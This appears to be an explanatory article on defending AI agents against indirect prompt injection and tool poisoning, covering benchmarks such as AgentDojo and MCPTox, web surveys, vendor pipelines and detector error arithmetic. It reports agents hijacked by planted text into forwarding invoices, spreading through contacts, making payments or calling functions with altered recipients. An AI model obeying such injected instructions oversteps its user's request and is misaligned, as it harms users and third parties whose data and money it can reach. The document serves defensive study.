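# Multi-stage screening of function names and tool results against indirect prompt injection

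## Why instructions hidden in tool results are a different threat from hostile users

An AI agent is a language model connected to software functions, or tools, that search the web, read a mailbox or move money. The model writes a request, an ordinary program carries it out, and the result is added to the text the model reads next. In a prompt injection attack, someone gets the model to read text that it treats as an instruction. The attacker in *direct prompt injection* is the user, who types the text into the conversation. In *indirect prompt injection*, a third party plants the text in a web page, email or document and waits for an agent to fetch it.

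Developers defend agents against indirect injection with screening pipelines. A pipeline runs a series of checks on the functions' names and descriptions, the text the functions return, and the model's next request. Each check can pass, change, refer or stop what it receives. Many chat systems already filter what their users type, but that filter is not enough because of how function calls work.

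### The function-call cycle

Take an office assistant with three functions, `read_email`, `search_web` and `send_email`. A user asks it to summarise this week's emails from suppliers.

1. The application puts together the text that the model will read: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and the *tool metadata*, meaning each function's name, its description in plain language and the definitions of its parameters.
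2. The model chooses a function from that metadata and writes a *function call* (or *tool call*; the two names mean the same). Here the call consists of the name `read_email` and two arguments, a list of senders and a range of dates.
3. The application runs the function, using the user's own access to the mailbox.
4. The function returns the text of six emails. The application adds this *tool result* to everything the model has read so far.
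5. The model reads the longer text and either writes another call or answers the user.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle as a loop that stops only when the agent judges the task complete. The test tasks in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) take up to 18 chained calls, and any of those calls may bring in text that a stranger wrote.

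Suppose that one of the six emails contains, below the delivery dates, a line telling the assistant to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. The line enters at step 4 along with everything else. If the model obeys it, step 5 produces a `send_email` call that the user never asked for. (Step 1 can also be attacked by hiding instructions in the metadata, which is called *tool poisoning*.) Gibney tested a similar attack in a laboratory in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, using a hidden instruction in an email and a single summariser with no guard. The instruction took over every run. Because the system was unprotected and set up for the test, the result shows that the attack can work, but not how often it works against a commercial product.

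### Why the model cannot tell an order from a document

A language model receives one sequence of text. Markers show which parts came from the developer, the user or a function, and developers train models to give these parts different weight, but no mechanism enforces the weighting. Debenedetti and colleagues describe models as "lacking a formal way to distinguish instructions from data". Programmers largely fixed a similar weakness in databases by sending commands and values separately, so that a customer's name can never run as a command, but an ordinary language model has no separate channel for data.

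Ordering the model to ignore all instructions in tool results would make an agent useless for many tasks, because users often delegate decisions to the contents of a file or web page. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a named file, and in another, to invite a colleague whose address is on her website. To pay the bill, the agent has to act on the sum and account number it finds there. Microsoft, in an account of its own defences, makes the general point that any text is put into a model's input to influence the output. A defence therefore has to separate the influence the user wanted from the influence the user did not want, and no marker in the text distinguishes the two.

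*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that this assumption fails when an application retrieves outside text, and they compared processing such text with running arbitrary code. They built a mock chat application on GPT-4 with similar tools to the office assistant's: search, sending and receiving email, an address book and a small memory. In one demonstration, an incoming email made the assistant look up the user's contacts and forward the message to them, so that it spread like a computer worm. In another, the assistant saved part of the injected text to its memory, and the injection took control of it again in a later session when the user asked about their last conversation.

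These demonstrations used prepared content, and the paper gives no success rates for them. In at least one, instructions planted in code comments for a code-completion tool to pick up lost much of their effect inside larger applications. The paper's lasting contribution is its account of where the attack enters the system.

### Direct and indirect injection compared

| | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
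|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | A third party with no access to the conversation |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly the operator, whose restrictions or hidden instructions the user gets past | The user, and anyone whose data the user can reach |
| Permissions at work | The attacker's own | The victim's |
| When the text arrives | With the request, before the model's first step | After a function call, at any point in the task |
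| What a filter on the user's message checks | The attack | A harmless request |
| Harmless text around it | Often little | Often a great deal |

The damage depends most on permissions. A hostile user of the office assistant can misuse only their own mailbox, while instructions hidden in the supplier's email can make the assistant misuse someone else's. Microsoft notes that a message a hijacked assistant sends to the user's colleagues will pass the standard checks against forged senders, because it comes from the user's account. Information can also leak without `send_email`. Greshake and colleagues showed that functions that seem only to read, such as a web search, can carry information to an attacker inside the query.

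The row on filters shows why the existing guard fails. When Greshake and colleagues tested Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant, it ended the session if a user typed in a jailbreak, which is a prompt meant to talk a model out of its restrictions. When the model picked up such a prompt indirectly, it complied. The office assistant would behave the same way. A filter on the user's message checks "summarise this week's supplier emails" and correctly finds nothing wrong. The application fetches the email only after the filter has run, and nothing in the cycle sends the tool result back through it. A more accurate classifier in the same position would do no better, so the check has to sit between the function and the model.

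Moving the check brings a new difficulty, because the same words can be an attack or a legitimate request. "Forward this invoice" is an ordinary instruction when the user types it, but hostile when it appears in a supplier's email and is addressed to the assistant. In a third case, probably the most common, the supplier's bookkeeper writes "please forward this invoice to your accounts department" and is addressing a person. A screen that checks only the sentence must either let the attack through or block the bookkeeper's request. To do better, it also needs the text's source, its intended reader and the user's request. The user's request matters because the user may have asked the assistant to do whatever the supplier needs, which would include forwarding the invoice to the accounts department.

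Bhagwatkar and colleagues assume that the user is honest and treat every tool result as potentially hostile. This is a sensible rule for deciding what to screen, but it can't be used to decide what to remove, because the five harmless emails come from the same untrusted source as the malicious sixth.

Tool results are also harder to screen because they can contain a lot of harmless text. A tool result in AgentDojo can run to about 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the attack may be a single sentence. If the screen discards the whole result, it removes the injection but also the information the user needs, such as delivery dates.

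### Injections on the public web

Two reports from April 2026 examined whether anyone uses indirect prompt injection outside laboratories. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of websites with monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. It searched for well-known phrases to find candidates, used its Gemini model to check whether the suspicious text belonged to the document around it, and had people review what remained. The phrase search alone would have been of little use because most of the matches were harmless, many of them research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

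The remaining injections had varied aims. Some site owners played pranks on AI assistants or asked them to add context to a summary. Others promoted their own business over competitors, or tried to keep agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were designed to steal data, and some to get the reader's files deleted. Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found a relative rise of 32% in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026.

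The percentage alone does not justify calling this rise a sharp uptick, as Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* does. Google did not give the underlying counts, so the rise could be from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The scan also left out most social media and every page behind a login, and Google says it may have missed uncommon wordings. The scan recorded what people publish, and Google did not report testing whether any agent obeyed. Google judged that the file-deletion attempt it reproduced was unlikely to succeed.

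The other April report, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* from the security company Forcepoint, analyzes ten injections that the company found on live pages by searching for phrases such as "If you are an LLM". Four were in HTML comments, four used styling that hides text from human visitors, one was in the page's metadata and one was in plain view. The worst gave instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, including which buttons to press. Others contained a request for an API key (a password for a software service) or a command to delete what looks like a backup directory. Several are hard to take seriously, such as an instruction to offer a poem about corn and not discuss the page, and another to scatter the word "cows" through every summary.

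There is little evidence for Sewani's claims that these attacks are weaponised and that the repeated wording across sites is a sign of organised tooling. The report documents no agent that obeyed any of the ten examples and no payment that went through, and ten chosen examples can't show how common such attacks are. Help Net Security read both reports and noted that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

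A larger academic survey, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), supports the more cautious reading. It searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 Common Crawl for 3,963 suspicious phrases and validated all the matches, partly by hand. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections, on 9,676 pages. That is about 8 pages in a million, and it is a lower bound because the search could find only phrasings on its list. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 injections, and only 54 templates covered 95% of them. This bears on Sewani's inference, because site owners of every kind copy one another's wording, so a shared template is weak evidence of a shared organiser.

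The motives behind the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were also fairly mild. About 78% of the injections came from the site's own operator. Thousands were defensive, meant to forbid the reuse of personal data or to expose automated visitors. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets. Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the injections worked in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised the affected pages. Compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. This matters for tool results because functions often strip a page or an email down to plain text before they return it.

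More deliberate attacks had appeared by July 2026. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns, one of which posed as the documentation for a Python software package. Hidden text on the page presented a $3 licence as the fix for an error message, and ten code repositories under one account pointed to similar sites. Zscaler, a security company, tested 26 models in an agent that had a payment function with no spending limit, in a sandbox with no real money, and four of them paid. In the other campaign, a fake site impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Two of the 26 models treated it as genuine, but none did when the tester also supplied the real site. The attacker's wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the scam asked for, so Zscaler suspected that it came from earlier schemes. These campaigns qualify the April finding of low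 sophistication, but this evidence does not include a confirmed loss by an agent in the wild.

All of these surveys cover public pages, but the office assistant's exposure depends on what people send to its user, and nobody can crawl private mailboxes. Microsoft says that indirect injection is among the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to the company. Those reports show that products have been open to the attack, but not how many criminals have tried it.

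### How researchers test defences

Researchers have few recorded attacks to learn from, so they build their own. AgentDojo, one of the most widely used environments for this, simulates four settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has working functions and a *state*, such as the contents of an inbox, which the functions read and change.

Each AgentDojo test pairs a *user task* with an *injection task*. The user task is an honest request, such as "How many appointments do I have today?" The injection task is the attacker's goal, such as sending the user's security code to an outside address. AgentDojo inserts the attacker's text into data that the agent must read to do the user task, such as the body of an email. The agent can then make any number of function calls, after which two small programs check the outcome. The *utility function*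 uses the agent's answer and the state before and after the run to check whether the user got what they asked for. The *security function* checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the judge.

The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The 2024 version had 40 × 6 pairs in the workspace, 21 × 5 in Slack, 20 × 7 in travel and 16 × 9 in banking, or 629 in all. Bhagwatkar and colleagues count 949 in the version they used. The benchmark was still in use in May 2026, when *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers on it.

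*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that AgentDojo also runs each attacker's goal as if the user had requested it, to check whether the agent can do it. Without that check, an agent that is simply unable to complete the attacker's task can appear secure. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even after they began following the injected instructions.

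Five rates recur in the research on screening. The first two describe a detector, the other three a whole agent.

| Rate | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Attacks that the detector flags | All attacks |
| False-positive rate | Harmless items that the detector flags | All harmless items |
| Attack success rate | Tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted | All attacked tasks |
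| Benign utility | User tasks that the agent completes | All user tasks, with no attack present |
| Utility under attack | User tasks that the agent completes | All attacked tasks |

Suppose a detector reads 200 emails, 20 of which contain an injection. If it flags 18 of those 20, its recall is 90%. If it also flags 9 of the 180 harmless emails, its false-positive rate is 5%. Calculating either figure requires knowing which emails contain injections. Researchers can count the genuine matches in the web surveys, but they can't calculate recall because nobody knows how many injections the surveys missed.

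An agent's attack success rate and utility do not follow directly from its detector's error rates. An injection the detector misses does no harm if the model ignores it, and a false alarm does not affect the user unless the pipeline acts on it. The two utility measures are needed because an assistant can reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing to read any email, which would make it unhelpful to users.

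An agent under attack can complete both the user's task and the attacker's, so utility under attack can't be calculated by subtracting the attack success rate from 100%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured GPT-4o on AgentDojo with no defence and reported a benign utility of 83%, a utility under attack of 50% and an attack success rate of 58%. The last two add up to more than 100%, so the agent must sometimes have completed both tasks. The office assistant might deliver a good summary after forwarding the invoice, and its user would have no reason to look further. Debenedetti and colleagues define utility under attack more strictly, counting only cases that the agent solves without adversarial side effects, so figures from different papers are comparable only when the definitions match.

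The choice of attack affects the numbers at least as much. The standard AgentDojo attack is a generic message telling the agent that it must do the attacker's task before the user's. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops one attack but is weak against others, so they made it possible to add new attacks. These include *adaptive attacks*, which the attacker revises to beat the defence being tested. They also sometimes count a case as lost if any one of several attacks succeeds, which is closer to a real attacker's position, since a real attacker can send a second email when the first one fails.

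## How the stages are ordered and how their errors combine

The gap between the function and the model is the most obvious place for a check, but a pipeline has three other chances to act. The office assistant would come to them in this order:

1. When someone registers a function, the pipeline checks its metadata, to catch hidden instructions that the model would otherwise read at every step.
2. When the function returns, the pipeline reads the tool result and reaches a *verdict* (allow, review or block), to find an injection before the model acts on it.
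3. When the verdict is review or block, the pipeline decides what the model gets in place of the original text, to save as much of the user's task as it safely can.
4. When the model proposes its next function call, the pipeline compares the call with the user's request, to stop an injection that nothing has recognised so far.

The registration check runs before the user makes a request. The call check runs later, when the pipeline has the request, the results so far and a specific action to check, such as a `send_email` call to an outside address. The pipeline can refuse that action without identifying the sentence in an email that caused it.

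Real systems divide the cycle more finely. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open standard from June 2026 for placing such checks, defines eight points: start-up, the user's input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, the final answer, and shutdown. At each point a policy can allow, warn, deny or escalate. The metadata check fits naturally at start-up, when the policy evaluates the agent's configuration. Before a model call, the policy receives everything the model is about to read, so it could in principle detect an instruction split across two emails that each look harmless.

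### The Microsoft, Google and Perplexity designs

Microsoft divides its defences into prevention, detection and limiting the impact. For prevention, it uses carefully written system prompts and a technique called Spotlighting, which puts random markers around outside text, inserts a symbol throughout it or encodes it, and tells the model not to follow instructions in text treated this way. For detection, it uses Prompt Shields, a trained classifier that Microsoft's Foundry platform can run on both user input and tool results. To limit the impact, it narrows the agent's permissions, closes known routes for leaking data and asks for the user's consent before certain actions.

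Microsoft also distinguishes *probabilistic* defences, such as classifiers, which make an attack less likely to work, from *deterministic* ones, which guarantee that a particular attack cannot succeed, whatever the model does. For example, an application that never loads images from external addresses cannot leak data through an image's address. The newest additions are deterministic. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES, which labels every piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and carries those labels through tool calls.

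Google described its design for the Gemini assistant in two publications. One of them, *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), lists five layers on top of the model's own training: classifiers that read emails and files, reminders to the model to keep to the user's task, removal of suspicious links and outside images, user confirmation before risky operations, and notices that tell the user about a blocked attack. The classifiers judge each item separately. If they find malicious instructions in every item, Gemini blocks the response, and if they find them in only some, it filters those out. With this design, the office assistant would leave out the sixth email and summarise the other five.

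The 2026 instalment, Gavish's *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, sorts the same defences by how quickly Google can change them. Gavish writes that a central policy engine holds the deterministic rules, including rules on how function calls may follow one another. Google can update these rules by editing a configuration, whereas classifiers need retraining on synthetic variants of each new attack, and defences built on language models need new prompts. Google simulates attacks with and without each defence to measure what it contributes. That is the right experiment for a layered system, but Gavish reports no results from it except that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often.

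Perplexity, the company behind the Comet browser, has published the most detail. Its pipeline, which Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseSafe*, describe, works as follows:

1. Developers flag every function that could return untrusted content, such as web pages, emails, calendar entries and uploaded files. Functions that only compute something generally stay unflagged.
2. A call to a flagged function starts a scan, which runs while the model plans its next step.
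3. The pipeline strips out any summaries or notes that an AI system has added and scans only the raw text, because an injection may already have influenced the summary.
4. It cuts long text into chunks and classifies them in parallel. One malicious chunk condemns the whole document.
5. Borderline cases go to a slower reasoning model.
6. A placeholder replaces a condemned result. It tells the model what happened, so that the model doesn't simply try again, but leaves out the details of the attack.

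On a test set in which about half the pages were malicious, the classifier had a recall of 84.1%, a *precision* (the share of its flags that are correct) of 97.8%, and a median delay of under a second. Zhang and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of 1%, but their reported balanced accuracy implies about 1.7%.

In the October 2026 version, *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained two much smaller detectors on pairs of pages that differ only in whether an injection is present. The text detector wrongly flags 1.35% of harmless pages when it reads their HTML code and 7.40% when it reads them as Markdown, a simplified text format. It costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the frontier models in the comparison.

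| Checkpoint | Microsoft | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata at registration | Possible at start-up | None in its published accounts | Developers flag risky functions, with no scan of the wording |
| Result on return | Prompt Shields | Trained classifiers | Trained classifier on raw text |
| Flagged result | Block or other defensive action | Filter the bad items, or block if all are bad | Placeholder |
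| Next call | Policy rules, user's consent | Policy rules, user's confirmation | Left to a separate scanner |

Microsoft and Google both expect some injections to get past their classifiers, so they follow the classifiers with rules and requests for user approval. Perplexity likewise presents BrowseSafe as one component of a larger system. How much protection each extra layer adds depends on how the layers' errors combine.

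### Two ways to combine detectors

Suppose two detectors read the same tool result, and each misses 10% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless results. Their miss rates (100% minus recall) are m₁ and m₂, and their false-positive rates are f₁ and f₂.

A cautious pipeline blocks the result if either detector flags it. An attack then gets through only if both miss it, and a harmless result gets through only if both pass it. If the detectors err independently of each other:

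- joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂ = 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%
- joint false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) = 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 3.96%

Misses multiply, while false alarms very nearly add up. A pipeline can also require both detectors to flag a result before it blocks, which reverses the pattern:

- joint miss rate = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) = 1 − 0.90 × 0.90 = 19%
- joint false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂ = 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%

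All four results assume that the detectors' errors are independent. If the detectors make exactly the same mistakes, both rules give a miss rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and the second detector adds overhead without improving accuracy. Under the cautious rule, the combined miss rate is always m₁ times the share *of the first detector's misses* that the second also misses. If the errors are independent, that share equals m₂.

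BrowseSafe applies the cautious rule to the chunks of a single document. This protects against an injection deep in a long page, but it also makes false alarms more likely on long pages. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless chunks, and its errors were independent, a harmless page of ten chunks would have a 9.6% chance of being flagged.

### A worked example of escalation

Most pipelines with a slow, accurate stage use *escalation*, in which a faster stage checks everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. If the slow stage must confirm before anything is blocked, blocking requires flags from both stages. As an invented example, suppose an agent service handles 10,000 tool results, 10 of which contain an attack.

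| | Attacks | Harmless results |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive | 10 | 9,990 |
| Cheap stage flags | 9.5 (95%) | 799 (8%) |
| Slow stage confirms | 8.6 (90% of those flagged) | 40 (5% of those flagged) |

The pipeline's recall is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, and its false-positive rate is 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.4%. The slow stage cannot recover the 5% of attacks that the fast stage passed, so the fast stage should be set to flag even slightly suspicious results. The slow stage's rates have to be measured on results that the fast stage has flagged. The harmless results in that group are the ones that most resemble attacks, so a false-positive rate measured on ordinary emails would probably be too low.

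A false-positive rate of 0.4% sounds excellent, yet 40 false alarms stand beside 8.6 detections, so fewer than one flag in five is correct. This is the effect of the *base rate*, the share of results that contain an attack at all. With base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The example's base rate of 0.1% gives a precision of 17.6%. Benchmarks contain a far higher proportion of attacks. In the AgentDojo runs collected for *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the latest tool result contained an injection at 16% to 25% of the points where the model had to respond, depending on the portion of the data. At a base rate of 20%, the same pipeline would have a precision of 98%. On public web pages, where Khodayari and colleagues found about 8 injections per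 million pages, it would raise roughly 4,000 false alarms for every 7 detections. Precision on a benchmark is therefore almost no guide to precision in deployment. Recall and the false-positive rate carry over better, provided that the attacks and the harmless text are similar in both settings.

Perplexity's traffic shows the effect at scale. To build their benchmark, Chen and colleagues took pages that a deployed browser agent had read and that a classifier or a list of suspicious phrases had flagged, which left 1,092,957 pages after duplicates were removed. Three language models voted twice each on every page, and a page counted as a real injection if at least four of the six votes agreed. Only 58,036 pages, or 5.3%, passed. The classifier had supplied about 603,000 of the candidates, so even if every confirmed page came from it, only about a tenth of its flags were right. A low classifier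 threshold could explain part of this, and the voting models may have rejected some real injections, but the figure is close to what the formula predicts for a rare attack.

### False alarms and delay over a whole task

A user's task can involve many tool results, so the chance of a false alarm grows with each one. If each harmless result has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, a task with 20 of them has a 7.7% chance of at least one (1 − 0.996²⁰), and a task with 100 has a 33% chance. According to Zhang and colleagues, complex browser tasks can take dozens or even hundreds of calls. The two-detector pipeline that blocks on any flag has a 3.96% false alarm rate per result, so it would interrupt 55% of 20-result tasks.

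These figures again assume that false alarms are independent, which is doubtful within one person's mailbox. If a supplier's standard footer looks like an injection, every email from that supplier will trigger a false alarm. The average number of false alarms stays the same, but a few users get most of them, and those users are likely to switch the screen off or stop reading its warnings.

Delay also accumulates. Suppose the fast stage takes 10 milliseconds and the slow stage takes 2 seconds. In the example, the fast stage escalates 809 of 10,000 results, so the mean delay per result is 10 + 0.0809 × 2,000, or about 172 milliseconds. Checking 20 results one after another would take about 3.4 seconds, compared with 40 seconds if they all went straight to the slow stage. The delay is uneven, though. About 92% of results take 10 milliseconds and the rest take just over 2 seconds, and a task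 with 20 harmless results has an 81% chance of at least one long wait.

The mean delay depends heavily on which model runs the slow stage. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 took about 2 seconds per page and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 23 to 36. With a 30-second slow stage, the mean delay in the example would rise to 2.4 seconds per result.

BrowseSafe hides some of this delay by scanning while the model plans. If planning takes 1.5 seconds, a 2.01-second scan adds only about half a second. This is safe only if the pipeline holds back the model's next call until the verdict arrives, since the model may already be planning from hostile text. Dong and colleagues instead reduce the computation the lightweight stage needs. Their detector applies a linear formula to values that the agent's model already computes as it reads. A high score makes the model start its response with a short passage of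 reasoning about injections. On difficult AgentDojo settings, this reduced the attack success rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 34.6% to 0%.

### Detectors that fail on the same attacks

The 1% figure for two detectors is the least reliable number in this arithmetic because it assumes that the detectors miss attacks independently. Chen and colleagues provide a direct test of that assumption. They gave GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, the same pages as HTML, as Markdown and as an accessibility tree (the outline of a page that screen readers use). The accuracies and false-positive rates they report imply that the model caught about 74%, 62% and 74% of the attacks in the three forms. If the misses were independent, about 2.6% of attacks would escape all three readings, but 12.3% did, nearly five times as many.

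The extra readings still helped, because the best single form missed 26.3%. They also added false alarms. The model wrongly flagged 35% of harmless pages on the accessibility tree alone, so a pipeline that blocked a page whenever any reading flagged it would block at least that share of harmless pages.

Different models should share fewer mistakes than one model reading a page three times, but many of the same types of attack are still hard for them to detect. Zhang and colleagues tested more than 20 detectors and found that they tended to be more or less accurate on the same types of attack. Most easily detected attempts to extract an agent's standing instructions but were less accurate on attacks written in languages other than English.

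A second invented example shows how this makes multiplying the miss rates misleading. Suppose that 80% of attacks are crude, and each of two detectors misses 2% of them. The other 20% are subtle, and each detector misses 42% of those. Each detector's overall miss rate is still 10%. Even if their errors are independent within each group, the pair misses 3.6% of all attacks, not the 1% that multiplying the overall rates gives. An attacker who works out which attacks are subtle and sends only those gets past both detectors 17.6% of the time.

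The model behind the detectors is a further layer, since it may ignore an injection that reaches it. Failures overlap here too. Chen and colleagues ran an automated attacker against seven agents on 1,024 tasks, tuning the attack to each agent separately. The attacker succeeded against all seven on 27.7% of the tasks. If the agents failed independently, the expected figure would be 12.4%, the product of the seven attack success rates. The highest possible figure is 30.7%, the success rate against the most resistant agent, so the other six all failed on about nine in ten of the tasks where that agent failed.

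When Chen and colleagues separately asked models to classify pages, the models flagged the injection in 74% of the cases in which they followed it during a task. A separate screening call to the same model can therefore catch much of what it would otherwise obey, although about a quarter of the harmful cases would still get through.

### Repeated attempts

If each of an attacker's emails has an independent chance p of getting past the screen, the chance that at least one of n emails does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The escalation pipeline misses 14.5% of attacks, so ten different emails would have a 79% chance of getting at least one through. With a miss rate of 1%, 69 emails would be enough for a 50% chance. A low miss rate per email therefore offers less protection than it seems to, although an email that gets past the screen can still fail.

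Attempts are not independent, so the formula can give a rate that is too high or too low. The automated attacker in *BrowseSafe++* had up to 64 attempts per task and revised the injection after each failure, based on what the agent had done. The original injections, copied from real websites, succeeded on 0.49% of tasks against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 2.05% against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. At those rates, 64 independent attempts would succeed on 27% and 73% of tasks, but the measured rates were 65% and 31%. The attacker evidently learned from its failures against GPT-5.5. Against Sonnet 5, it seems to have been unable to succeed on many tasks however often it tried. The success rate of a single attempt was therefore a poor predictor of which agent would better resist repeated attempts.

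This attacker could see how the agent responded each time, which a stranger sending emails usually can't. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes automated attackers with different levels of knowledge, including one that sees only the system's text output and not its internal probabilities. What a pipeline reveals when it blocks something therefore affects its later miss rate. BrowseSafe leaves the details of an attack out of its placeholder partly so that attackers can't use the agent's answer to improve their next attempt.

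Correlated failures and repeated attempts together are the best argument for the deterministic rules in the production designs. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that detection typically lowers an attack's chance of success without eliminating any class of attack, and that even a minimal failure rate is unacceptable for agents with access to email or banking. The second claim is too strong, since people accept small failure rates in most software, including banking software. But a rule that forbids `send_email` to outside addresses has a miss rate of zero for that action, however many times the attacker tries and however correlated the detectors' errors are. The rule doesn't stop a web search that carries data out in its query, and it also prevents the user from emailing a reply to a supplier.

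### When a stage gives no verdict

A stage can time out, crash or, if it is a language model, refuse to answer. When this happens, a pipeline that *fails open* lets the result through as if the stage had approved it, while one that *fails closed* blocks it. The Agent Control Specification fails closed when an error occurs in a policy, the evidence for it or the processing of the verdict.

In the escalation example, suppose the slow stage times out on 2% of what it receives. Failing open loses about 0.2 of the 8.6 detections, and failing closed raises the false alarms from 40 to 55. Both effects are small, but if the slow stage goes down completely, a pipeline that fails open blocks nothing, while one that fails closed blocks all 799 results that the fast stage flagged by mistake. An attacker may also be able to influence whether the slow stage times out, because longer and more complicated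 text takes longer to check. They could then use a delay to get an injection through a pipeline that fails open, or to keep users from their own mail if it fails closed.

Failing closed can flag many more harmless pages when a model often refuses to classify them. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5.1 declined to classify between 25% and 30% of the pages. Among the harmless HTML pages it did classify, it wrongly flagged 6.5%. Counting every refusal as a flag raised the rate to 23.6%.

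A pipeline can also fail open without an error. In Microsoft's Foundry, the safety settings that a developer assigns to an agent completely replace those of the underlying model. Foundry does not scan tool results if the agent's settings include no control for them, even if the model has strict checks.

The choice can differ by function. If the scan of an email times out, the office assistant could still summarise the email while the pipeline refuses any `send_email` call until the scan finishes. Zhang and colleagues propose a related arrangement for borderline results that the pipeline lets through. The detector passes its uncertainty to the scanner that checks the next call's arguments, and that scanner becomes stricter. They leave measuring how much this helps to future work.

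## Checking function names, descriptions and parameters

A rule that treats `read_email` and `send_email` differently works only if the pipeline can identify the function, and often it has only a name to go by. The model receives the name as text, together with the description and parameters, so the name can contain instructions. The application uses the name to identify the function, so someone can imitate the name, offer a second function under the same name, or keep the name while changing the function behind it. The pipeline can also use the name as a routing key to choose how strictly to screen what the function returns.

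The risk is low when a developer writes every function for an agent, but it grows when the agent uses functions that strangers wrote. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in late 2024, has made this easy. Under MCP, separate programs called *servers* offer functions, and an application connects to a server and downloads the metadata of its functions. Anyone can publish a server. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) counted 21,643 of them in the official registry in August 2026.

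### Instructions hidden in descriptions

Suppose the office assistant's user adds a currency converter from an outside server. The converter's description explains how to convert euros into dollars, but also contains a made-up rule about who should receive outgoing emails. The model reads that rule at the start of every session. When the user asks it to email a colleague, it calls the genuine `send_email` with the wrong recipient. The converter never runs, so monitoring its calls would not reveal the attack.

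Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, measured how often this kind of tool poisoning works. They took 45 live MCP servers with 353 genuine functions, added a poisoned function to a server's list, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded the call it proposed. An attack succeeded only if the model used a genuine function to do what the poisoned description asked. Across 20 model settings the average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in under 3% of cases. (Wang and colleagues put the number of test cases at 1,348, but their breakdown by type adds up to 1,497, and some later work cites 1,312.)

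These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current models. The differences between types of attack may last longer. Attacks that changed one argument of a call the user wanted, as in the converter example, succeeded 46.7% of the time. Attacks that made the model call a different function succeeded 36.7% of the time when the poisoned function was disguised as the one the user needed, and 26.7% when it was disguised as a background process. A check that only compares function names with the user's request would miss changed arguments, the most successful type of attack.

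Wang and colleagues also took attacks from InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections in tool results, and moved them into descriptions. Against the model Qwen3-8b with reasoning mode on, these succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for attacks written for descriptions. They suggest that an injection in a tool result benefits from being the newest text in the model's context, whereas a description is one of many present from the start. A detector trained only on injected emails may therefore miss attacks written for metadata.

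*Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents* (Dolcetti, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2026) tested four small open models on 172 requests that each needed a single function call. The "simple tool poisoning" attack added a malicious function for the model to call and inserted an instruction into every description in the list. It succeeded 95% of the time against Qwen3 8B and between 12% and 51% of the time against the other three. The "renaming" attack was split between the functions' descriptions and their code, which the models in this test could also read. Despite its label, it left the functions' names unchanged. It succeeded 74% of the time against Qwen3 8B and at most 2% against the others.

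This test gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage by letting them write every description in the list, since a malicious MCP server can write only its own. The MCPTox design, which places a poisoned function among genuine ones, is closer to what an attacker could do.

Estimates of the prevalence of poisoned descriptions vary widely. Hasan and colleagues found tool poisoning in 5.5% of a random sample of 83 servers (four or five servers), as cited by Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) analysed 67,057 servers in six registries and found 18 with suspicious descriptions, or about 3 in 10,000. Kraishan searched the source code of 14,353 servers for known patterns and found none.

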